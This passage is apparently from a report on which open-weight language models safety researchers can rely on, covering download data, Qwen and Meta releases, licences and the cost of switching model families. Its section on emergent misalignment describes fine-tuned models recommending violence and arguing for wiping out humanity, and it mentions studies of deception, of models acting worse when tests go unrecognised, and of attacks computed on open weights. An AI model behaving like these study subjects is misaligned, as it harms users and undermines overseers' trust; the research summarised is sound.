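But on 23 May 2026, Llama models from 2024 were still the most downloaded in the two size classes that safety researchers have used most. Lambert and Brand collected the figures, which count all downloads since release.

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Most downloaded Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5B | Qwen3-VL 2B Instruct, 206.8 million | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, 68.6 million |
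| 7–9B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 152.4 million | The same |
| 10–50B | gpt-oss-20b, 68.3 million | Llama 3.2 11B Vision Instruct, 17.9 million |
| 50–100B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 21.6 million | The same |
| 100–250B | gpt-oss-120b, 37.8 million | None in the top ten |
| Over 250B | DeepSeek-R1, 24.8 million | Llama 3.1 405B, 20.6 million |

Total downloads favour older models, which have been available for longer. But age alone doesn't explain Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's lead over similar Qwen models. It has averaged about 6.9 million downloads a month since release, compared with 6.7 million for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and 4.8 million for the newer Qwen3 8B.

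A more serious problem is that many downloads are automated. Longpre and colleagues found that software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. One popular program for running models, for example, routinely downloads a small pre-Llama Meta model to test itself. To filter out such downloads, they counted only downloads of models less than a year old. That rule would exclude every download of Llama 3.1 8B after July 2025, including those by researchers who use it deliberately, so it can't show how much of the model's popularity is real.

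Research papers are better evidence, because researchers must have chosen the model they used. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) studied the internals of seven models from different families. The researchers wanted a recent release from each family and the largest model that would run on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU. For Llama, they ended up with Llama 3.1 8B, which was two years old when the paper appeared. Neither Llama 3.3 nor any Llama 4 model would have fitted on the GPU at 16-bit precision.

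*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, November 2026) tested how a model's answer to one yes/no question shifts its answer to another. Sixteen of the 22 models were from the Qwen family, and Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral supplied two each. To see whether the effect depends on model size, Armstrong compared the internal changes that each answer causes. In Qwen3, the correlation between the similarity of those changes and how far the answer shifted rose from 0.43 at 0.6B to 0.83 at 32B, with a dip at 8B. In Llama 3.1 it rose from 0.70 at 8B to 0.85 at 70B, but two models are too few to show a trend. Qwen was the natural choice for the main comparison because it comes in many sizes, and Llama was useful as a check.

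Old Llama models remain in use partly because they fit common hardware and allow comparison with earlier results. Some institutions that cannot or will not use Chinese models have also stayed with Llama, according to a reply on Interconnects. There are also few recent replacements for a dense 70B model. The only Qwen models among the ten most downloaded at 50–100B parameters are two from the Qwen 2.5 generation, which began in September 2024, and Qwen3-Next, a mixture-of-experts model.

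### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba's recent decisions resemble Meta's. On 3 August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-Max, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). It also planned to release the weights of a 27B version. Fifteen weeks later it released Qwen4-Max, a new flagship of the same size, but kept the weights closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships.

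The break was probably less sharp than that suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (November 2025) had already described Alibaba's published Qwen3 weights as those of a "non-frontier model", while crediting DeepSeek, Z.ai and Meta with opening frontier models. Researchers who counted on Qwen to keep providing frontier weights had some warning.

Alibaba said Qwen4-Max scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. If Alibaba's claim is accurate, researchers lost the chance to study the internals of a model close to the frontier, as they also did with Muse Spark.

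Few of them could have run it, however, because 2.4 trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 4,800 GB, the memory of 60 GPUs with 80 GB each. University labs would have needed a service such as NDIF to host it. Whether Alibaba keeps releasing smaller models matters more to a lab that works with 8B or 70B models.

On the day Qwen4 launched, TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that small and medium models would follow with open weights. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) was the first report of one, 18 days later. That model has 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion per token, and its 16-bit weights need about 70 GB. It would fit on one 80 GB GPU, with little room left for long texts or for recording the model's internal activity. Meta never offered a Llama 4 model that would fit on one at 16 bits.

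The licence may become stricter too. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (August 2026) reported that Alibaba intended to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn with its next open-weight model. University labs would owe nothing under such terms, just as Llama's rule for companies with more than 700 million users never affected them. But a company that hosts Qwen for researchers might have to pay, and could pass on the cost or stop offering the model.

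The reported plan also suggests that Alibaba wants more income from its models, which would give it a reason to keep the most valuable one closed. Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max for $1.50 per million input tokens, and if it published the weights, it would have to compete with other companies hosting the model. Losing key staff or running short of computing power could also slow the smaller releases, whatever Alibaba intends.

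### Dependence on Qwen

By one measure, users of open models depend on Alibaba more than they ever did on Meta. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which Longpre and colleagues applied to model downloads. It adds up the squares of all the suppliers' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Concentration can be measured by summing the squares of developers' shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly. For new derivatives in February 2026, Qwen's 69% and Meta's 11% alone give 0.69² + 0.11² ≈ 0.49, and the other developers would add a little more. In August 2024, when Meta led with 44%, the index was at most 0.44² + 0.44² + 0.12² ≈ 0.40, because no other developer had a larger share than Meta. The supply of models for adaptation has therefore become more concentrated, and Qwen now leads instead of Meta.

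Other data show less dependence on Qwen. In the year to August 2025, Qwen's own account had 4.6% of downloads of models less than a year old, while DeepSeek's had 9.6%. (These figures include other kinds of models, such as image models, and exclude copies repackaged by other people.) Half of the 2026 papers that used a single model family, and an open-weight one, used Qwen. But most papers now use several families. The share that do rose from 45% in 2023 to 64% in 2026, and Dunivin's counts imply that those papers use 3.5 families on average.

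Research fields have relied on one model before. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of work on how language models represent syntax, found that 30% of all results came from Google's BERT, and 58% from BERT and its variants together. The review attributes this to BERT being available early, performing well and suiting many questions, and reports that researchers are now choosing from a wider range of models. The main drawback of relying on BERT was that findings about it might not hold for other models. Heavy use of Qwen carries the same risk even if Alibaba never closes another model.

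### The wider choice of suppliers

Researchers are arguably less vulnerable to one developer's retreat now than when they relied on Llama, because they have more models to choose from. Of the eight leading developers that the Future of Life Institute compared in November 2025, all but Anthropic had published the weights of at least one model. According to The Decoder's summary of a Stanford University analysis, at least a dozen Chinese institutions produce state-of-the-art models. If Alibaba stopped releasing small models, a lab could keep using its copies of Qwen and start new work on Gemma, GPT-OSS, Mistral or NVIDIA's Nemotron.

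Some of the alternatives have found many users. Lambert and Brand compare new models with others of similar size by calculating

relative adoption = a model's downloads after t days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class after t days.

At 180 days after release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model at the same age. NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B had 11 times as many at 60 days. Both companies are American, so their models are an option for institutions that avoid Chinese ones.

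Safety research already benefits from the wider choice of models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* used three families of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers had to train 60 autoencoders for Llama and Qwen, but for Gemma they could download a complete set that Google had published. Switching to a new model takes much less work when its supplier also publishes research tools for it.

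The main weakness of this argument is that most new entrants have few users. Interconnects describes their adoption as close to a rounding error. Researchers tend to produce tools, labelled data and results for whichever model most people use, so a lab that switches to a less popular one may have to produce much of that material itself. In an emergency, though, a less popular model can still be useful if it fits the lab's hardware and suits the study.

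The suppliers are also not fully independent of one another. In 2026, Meta and Alibaba each kept a flagship model closed and sold access to it, and other developers could face the same commercial pressure. A lab that uses both Qwen and DeepSeek has some protection against a decision by Alibaba, but not against a change in Chinese policy that affects both.

Researchers have the least choice among models with 50–100 billion parameters, the size that has been most useful for deception probes and model organisms. Of the ten most downloaded models in that range in May 2026, six were Llama models or derivatives, and Alibaba had made three of the other four. A researcher who wants neither Llama nor Qwen would probably have to use a smaller model, such as Gemma 3 27B, or a larger mixture-of-experts model, such as gpt-oss-120b.

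## Repeating a Llama study on another model family

A lab that moves a study from Llama to Qwen or Gemma can keep its questions and most of its code, but it has to rebuild almost everything it made from Llama's internals. It may also get a different result. Two widely studied experiments came out differently on different models, though it isn't clear in either case that the model family was the cause. Preparing a second family in advance takes time, so it is worthwhile only if a switch is likely enough or the comparison itself is useful.

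### What carries over and what has to be remade

| Part of the study | Works on a new family? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and training datasets | Yes | They are text, which any language model can read |
| Code | Mostly | The steps stay the same, but chat formats, layer names and the way words split into tokens differ |
| Labelled answers | Partly | They record what the old model wrote, not what the new one would write |
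| Sparse autoencoders | No | Each feature is a direction in one layer of one model |
| Probes | No | Their weights fit one model's internal activity |
| Steering directions | No | The same list of numbers means something else in another model |
| Derivatives, including adapters | No | They are changes to one model's weights |
| Baseline scores | No | Each model starts with its own abilities and habits |

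Armstrong's study of how one answer shifts the next illustrates this division. Every model got the same 3,600 pairs of yes/no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. The code needed small changes, such as using each model's own chat format and turning off Qwen3's reasoning mode. But Armstrong chose the layers, attention heads (the components that draw on earlier tokens) and steering directions separately for each model, using half of the subjects, and then tested them on the other half.

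Settings chosen for Llama could easily have failed on Qwen. In the Qwen models, information about the first answer stayed at that answer's token until 35–65% of the way through the layers. In Llama, Gemma and Mistral, it began to reach later tokens at 15–30%.

Side effects varied too. Removing the steering direction from every token in Gemma 2 27B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 1,440%. Leaving the first token alone cut the increase to 10%, and in 18 of the 19 tuned models this version raised perplexity by at most 1.3%. A lab that applies an intervention to a new model family therefore needs to check again that it hasn't simply broken the model.

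Armstrong's main finding held in every model tested, with at most 17% of the effect left after removing one shared direction. The finding about where the effect happens held less well. The ten most important attention heads accounted for all of the effect in the three smallest tuned models, but only 28–40% in the Llama and Qwen models with 70–72 billion parameters.

Autoencoders take the most work to replace, because somebody has to train new ones and interpret their features. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes a method that uses such features to prevent side effects of fine-tuning. The method's developers had tested it on only two models. The matching Llama and Qwen autoencoders on Neuronpedia come from a search for the same "misaligned persona" in both models, which needed a separate set of autoencoders for each.

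Baselines are quick to measure but easy to get wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5's base models did much worse at mathematics when prompted in Qwen's official chat format. A lab that measured its baseline in this format would credit its training with gains that came partly from the model getting used to the format.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then recommended violence for making quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked to show the behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

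Emergent misalignment was harder to produce in some open-weight models. In a LessWrong thread, *open problems in emergent misalignment*, one researcher put the rate at "small fractions of a percent", if it occurred at all. According to a later comment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct clearly does become misaligned, but insecure code alone is not enough and it takes other data, such as risky financial advice.

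Two larger studies support that comment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the results from 0 to 10, with 10 as fully aligned. They measured

gap = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code.

This subtraction removes the effect of the general damage that any fine-tuning can do. The table gives the gap for two runs with different random seeds, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

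| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others, including Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 4B–120B | Not significant | Not significant |

When they used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned.

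Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. Because models misbehave at different rates to begin with, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves.

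| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 |

Llama 3.3 70B was thus the second most susceptible of the eight models. But averaged over all the models, insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, while incorrect financial advice produced 0.18. The zero was partly due to the choice of questions, which missed a 0.18 shift in discrimination caused by the insecure code.

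These results don't show that Llama is special. Insecure code also failed to produce misalignment in the other models of similar size, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study that found the same for Qwen3 32B. In their own data, the effect was consistent only above 200 billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size (a correlation of 0.67). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, since insecure code lowered alignment in Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. Neither of the two larger studies tested a Llama model above 70B, so their results can't separate the effect of model family from that of size. Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B would be the obvious test. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model was Llama 3.3 70B.

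Training details also affect the result. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs of about 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 was still aligned at step 8 but became misaligned soon after. Llama 3.1 70B, in the run where it became misaligned, stayed aligned until step 28. A lab that stopped both at step 20 would wrongly conclude that only DeepSeek is vulnerable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data can also strengthen or remove the effect.

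Code can also run without errors and still have less effect on a new model. Domingues and colleagues suspect that this happened with Qwen3.8 27B, which hardly changed. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, so the team's adapters left an important part of the other 48 untouched. A lab should try a dataset that has worked on many models, such as the medical advice, before it concludes that a new family is immune.

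### Random rewards and Qwen's mathematics scores

In the second case, the result appeared on Qwen but mostly not on Llama. Developers often improve a model's mathematics through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

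| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a random coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards therefore produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2 (the Allen Institute for AI's open family), random rewards brought little improvement or lowered scores. They also tried two published training methods that need few or no correct answers. Both methods worked on Qwen but often did nothing for other families.

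Their explanation starts from Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. (One of their tables gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) After training on random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of answers. The Llama models never wrote code on their own, and forcing them to start with Python made them less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 64.4%.

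It is harder to explain why random rewards would strengthen any habit. The training method scores each answer relative to others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

With coin-toss rewards, the average advantage is zero, so training should reinforce good and bad habits equally. Shao and colleagues suggest that this balance is upset by clipping, a rule that limits how much a token's probability can rise in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can only reach 1.2%. The rule could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. In their tests, the reliable gains disappeared without clipping.

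Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite. Their Qwen runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also calculated that the main training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. Their alternative is that strong models gain because chance rewards do them less harm. If c out of G answers are correct, random rewards cost the correct answers an expected

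c × (G − c) ÷ G

of the advantage they should have had. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But it is also 1.75 if only two are correct, so the formula alone doesn't explain why weak models fail to gain. Chen and colleagues add that in strong models, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers.

They supported this with a Llama model that did improve, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150. It also improved with clipping, so the difference between Qwen and Llama can't be the whole explanation.

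Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included MATH-500. They gave models the first 60% of each problem in the benchmark, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problems from a benchmark published after both models were released. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 exaggerates the effect. Chen and colleagues' Llama result doesn't refute it, because they found signs of the same contamination in both the base model and the teacher model used to make their Llama model.

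Contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated problems to test copies of one 7B OLMo 2 model saved at different points in its training. A copy from the end of the main training stage gained an average of 4.3 points from random rewards. A copy from slightly later, in a stage with more carefully chosen data, gained 26.8 points. The second result was unstable, since four of the eight runs produced most of the gain. Only three of the 12 copies from that later stage gained more than 10 points on average.

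Mao and colleagues then trained two such copies on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later copy wrote the answers, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier copy gained 2.9. The quality of the answers therefore can't fully explain which copies benefit. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review, describes the question as still open.

The OLMo result is the most useful part of this dispute for a lab changing model families. Two versions of one model, with the same design and size, differed about as much as Qwen and Llama had. A family name only roughly identifies how a model was trained, and a finding may depend on training details the developer never published. One of the *Spurious Rewards* researchers wrote in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that such behaviour makes the Qwen models "messier to do science on". Llama may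 well have its own peculiarities, and a lab that has used nothing else is unlikely to have noticed them.

### When preparation pays

Suppose that an unprepared switch to another family costs a team 10 researcher-weeks and a prepared one costs 3. Keeping a second family ready costs 2 weeks, whether or not the switch happens. These figures are illustrative, and a team would have to put in its own. If p is the chance of having to switch during the project, then

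expected cost without preparation = 10p

expected cost with preparation = 2 + 3p.

Preparation is cheaper when 2 + 3p < 10p, which means that p must exceed 2/7, or about 29%.

This calculation assumes that the second family is useless unless the team switches. But the team can also use it to test whether a finding is general, which would have exposed the problem with random rewards early on. If that test is worth v weeks of work, preparation really costs only 2 − v, and the threshold becomes

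p > (2 − v) ÷ 7.

| Value of the comparison (weeks) | Chance of a switch above which preparation pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 or more | Always pays |

A team that would have spent two weeks checking its result on another family anyway should therefore start early, however reliable its supplier seems.

The threshold can also rise. If most of the work is labelling the new model's answers and the team can't do this in advance, a prepared switch might take 6 weeks instead of 3. With no added value from the comparison, the threshold would then be 2/4, or 50%. If a prepared switch still takes 3 weeks but upkeep takes 2 weeks every year, the threshold for a two-year project would be 4/7, or 57%.

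The relevant probability is that of having to switch models, which is often much lower than the probability that a supplier closes its next one. Muse Spark's closure forced a switch only on projects that needed the internals of each new Meta flagship. Expected time lost also doesn't account for deadlines, so a doctoral student who can't lose ten weeks before submitting a thesis may sensibly prepare even if a switch is unlikely.

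### What each hedge covers

A second family is the most expensive of four common hedges against supplier risk.

| Hedge | Access | Succession | Fit | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local copies of the weights | Yes | No | No | Partly, since the old licence usually still applies to the copy |
| Fixed versions | Partly, since they prevent unnoticed changes but not withdrawal | No | No | No |
| Code that works across families | Makes a switch cheaper | Makes a switch cheaper | Makes it cheaper to try other models | Makes a switch cheaper |
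| A second supplier | Yes, for new work | Yes, unless both stop | Partly, if its models suit the study | Yes, if its licence allows the work |

Local copies need only disk space. A lab should also save the licence, the chat format, and any adapters, autoencoders and labelled answers it uses, since somebody else may be hosting those too. A lab can't copy a closed model, so it can only request a dated version and keep the outputs.

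Fixing the version means recording the exact release a study used, along with the software and numerical precision. A model's name is not enough. For example, Qwen3 4B has two tuned versions made from the same base model. When Armstrong pushed the later version's internal activity towards "yes", its next answer moved towards "no" for 96% of questions. In the earlier version, this happened for at most 49% of questions. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the wrong version could think the original result was false.

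Code that works across model families makes other models easier to try, though it doesn't provide a new one. Test design can also help. Schreiber and Goldstein used unfinished sentences instead of questions so that the same test would work on both base and tuned models. Domingues and colleagues put all their datasets into one format, which lets other researchers add new datasets without rewriting the benchmark.

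When one supplier stops releasing models, researchers can get newer ones only from another. AuditBench's Qwen versions are a hedge against this, although 14B models may not replace 70B ones in every study. A model of similar size and design makes switching easier, but one with a very different training history is a better test of whether a finding is general. A derivative of the first model is a poor choice for either purpose. A result that holds for both Llama 2 and its derivative Vicuna may still be specific to Llama.

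## Meta's return to open weights in August to October 2026

Meta resumed publishing weights in August 2026, so labs looking for a second model family could consider it again. It released two models in ten weeks. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, is small enough for many of the labs that used Llama. Muse Spark Open is a version of the model that was Meta's flagship in August, and it needs far more memory than any Llama model. Meta kept its strongest models closed throughout this period.

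### The releases from August to October

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, more than a year after its last open model (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, 2026). He argued that the greatest danger from AI is control by a few companies, governments or people, and that the best protection is to distribute it widely. He also wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model at the time.

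Chan and Ortutay reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026) that the essay came out days after a Meta model hacked another company. Zuckerberg's answer to such risks was to give defenders more powerful AI rather than restrict access. He proposed that developers share copies of new models with the government during training. He did not offer these copies to safety researchers, who would also find them valuable for tracing where a behaviour came from.

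| Date (2026) | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Released |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 | Released |

*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when it launched the model. Wang called the model competitive with Claude Fable 5.1. Six weeks later Meta announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks Muse Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

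Wang then said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta does not seem to have opened any other language model by early December, and Muse Spark 1.3 apparently remains closed.

### What had changed since April

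In April, Meta had rated the first Muse Spark a high biological and chemical risk without mitigations, and most of those mitigations would have been useless on a downloaded copy. Six months later, it published the weights of a newer model from the same series. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta briefly justified this by saying that it had trained the model further for safety and tested it for the most severe risks, and that the model met the company's release thresholds. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report.

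The extra training cannot be the whole answer, because users can train refusals away. The framework Meta adopted in April requires it to test, before publishing a frontier model's weights, how dangerous the model could become if retrained. The result of that test would be the most informative part of the full report. By October Meta was calling its rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the requirements may have changed too.

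A better explanation is that other open models had caught up. Meta uses the same practical virology test in several of its reports, and its model card *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* adds two newer scores to those from April.

| Model | Released | Weights | Virology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Open | 26.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | By April 2026 | Open | 41.6% |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | 49.7% |
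| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 48.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | 37.0% |

In April, Muse Spark was 8.1 percentage points ahead of Kimi K2.5. Kimi K3 cut that lead to 1.7 points, so publishing a model like the April one would have added less to what attackers could already get. Meta used this reasoning for Muse Glimmer, judging it unlikely to enable new threats because larger open models were more capable. Meta did not give this reason when it announced Muse Spark Open, and version 1.2 may have more virology knowledge than the April version.

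Zuckerberg had also taken a less cautious view of the risk. In Meta's August essay, he wrote that criminals had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely done so. He said that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, and that governments should concentrate on controlling physical materials. A company that waits for such examples will release more models than a company that withholds them because of test scores. The essay also announced a new check, under which Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. But those directors would be judging a company that Zuckerberg controls, as he acknowledged.

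The commercial cost of opening the model had also fallen. By 15 October Meta had two newer generations to sell, and its licence for the open one required large companies to negotiate before using it. Nolan suggests that Meta also hoped to regain momentum and to win political support as an American alternative to Chinese open models. All of these reasons favour opening a model after a delay, and Muse Spark 1.2 had been closed for about two months when Meta published its weights.

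### Muse Spark Open as a research subject

Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model that has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It therefore does less arithmetic per token than Llama 3.3 70B but needs almost 12 times as much memory for its weights.

| Precision | Memory for the weights | 80 GB GPUs needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,632 GB | 21 |
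| 8-bit | 816 GB | 11 |
| 4-bit | 408 GB | 6 |

A server with eight such GPUs could hold the 4-bit weights and leave about 230 GB for long texts and recordings of the model's internal activity. Many universities have a server like this, but a research group would usually have to share it. Unsloth, which is outside Meta, has already made a suitable file, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

Meta advertises a cheaper option, which is to connect two Apple Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. Together they can hold the model at 8 bits but not at 16. They would be slow for research, though. At 8 bits the computer has to read 42 GB of weights for each token, and each machine reads 1.2 TB a second, so

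1,200 GB per second ÷ 42 GB per token ≈ 29 tokens per second

is the most they could manage if they handled their halves of the model in turn. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each, written one at a time, would take at least four days.

Researchers who need only the model's text output can avoid the hardware problem. Seven companies offered the model through their APIs on the first day, so anyone could run a jailbreak benchmark or a chat-only audit without Meta's approval. That was not possible with Muse Spark in April. To read or change the model's internal activity, a lab must run the weights itself or find a service that allows this.

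#### Differences from the models Meta sells

Muse Spark Open differs slightly from the model Meta launched in August because it received additional training. According to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's PyTorch team, this training was meant to make the model resist misuse when it runs without the filters and monitoring in Meta's products. Lambert reports that it lowered the model's score on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability by about one point. Some observers thought Meta had taken the newer Muse Spark 1.3 and damaged it with safety training, but Lambert considers a light adjustment of version 1.2 much more likely.

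A study of refusals in Muse Spark Open therefore measures safeguards that Meta built for the open version. The closed models could refuse more or less often, and their users also encounter protections outside the model.

Other findings are more likely to carry over from Muse Spark Open to the closed Muse Spark 1.3. The two share a base model, according to PyTorch, so they probably learned the same facts and many of the same internal representations before Meta tuned them separately. A lab could use the open weights to calculate an attack, then test whether it also works on version 1.3 through the API.

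Meta does not appear to have released that shared base model. Neither its announcement nor PyTorch's mentions one, and both describe the weights as those of the safety-trained model. Researchers cannot compare the model before and after tuning, just as they couldn't with Llama 3.3.

Outside researchers can now suppress the model's recognition of being tested and see whether it behaves worse, which they could not do in April. They would first have to check that Muse Spark Open still recognises tests as the original did.

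The extra safety training is worth studying because developers seldom describe training a model specifically to be safe without outside protections. A lab could measure how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the effect of that training. PyTorch says that TorchTitan, Meta's open training software, supported both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the model from the first day. But even to train a small adapter, a lab would have to keep all 816 billion parameters in memory.

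Researchers who want the most capable open model have better choices than Muse Spark Open. Lambert ranks it well ahead of other American open models but behind the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

### The Muse Model License

Meta's new licence for Muse Spark Open permits internal research, according to Lambert, so a university lab can run, probe and fine-tune the model. A company with total revenue above $20 million a month must get a separate licence before deploying it. Many more companies will reach that limit than Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users.

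Large universities also take in more than $240 million a year, but the limit should not affect them if they use the model only for internal research. It could affect companies that host the model for researchers. Meta's launch partners presumably have its agreement, but a new host above the limit would have to negotiate one.

The terms on outputs and derivatives are more awkward for safety research. Lambert reads the licence as applying its conditions to both, which leaves it unclear whether someone can safely train on the model's answers. If a lab had Muse Spark Open write 6,000 conversations and used them to plant a flaw in a Qwen model, it might have to attach Meta's terms to the resulting model organism, and could not be sure without legal advice. Llama's terms have been clearer since version 3.1, which lets people train other models on its outputs if they credit Llama.

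This is hard to reconcile with Meta's August essay, in which Zuckerberg defended distillation as part of how the open-source ecosystem works and wrote that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe.

Users must also accept an acceptable use policy. Llama's equivalent forbids deliberately removing safety measures, so a lab that plans to test how easily fine-tuning undoes Muse Spark Open's safeguards should check for a similar clause before it starts. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, if the Llama terms prohibit a project or are unclear about it, researchers can email Meta a detailed request, and Meta decides case by case.

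Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to act only on flagrant violations. That may reassure a start-up more than a university, whose lawyers have to approve what it publishes. He lists no restriction like the Llama 4 clause that barred people in the European Union from using the model. European labs should still check the full text, since he was summarising it for developers in general.

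### Muse Glimmer as a successor to Llama

Muse Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, is much simpler. It is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially. It doesn't exclude Europeans or require a particular name for derivatives. In the model card, Meta lists writing training data and judging other models' answers among the intended uses. These are the best terms Meta has offered on any of its main language models.

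The model is also dense, like the Llama models safety researchers used most, and its size falls in the gap Meta had left between 8B and 70B.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Muse Glimmer | Llama 3.3 70B |
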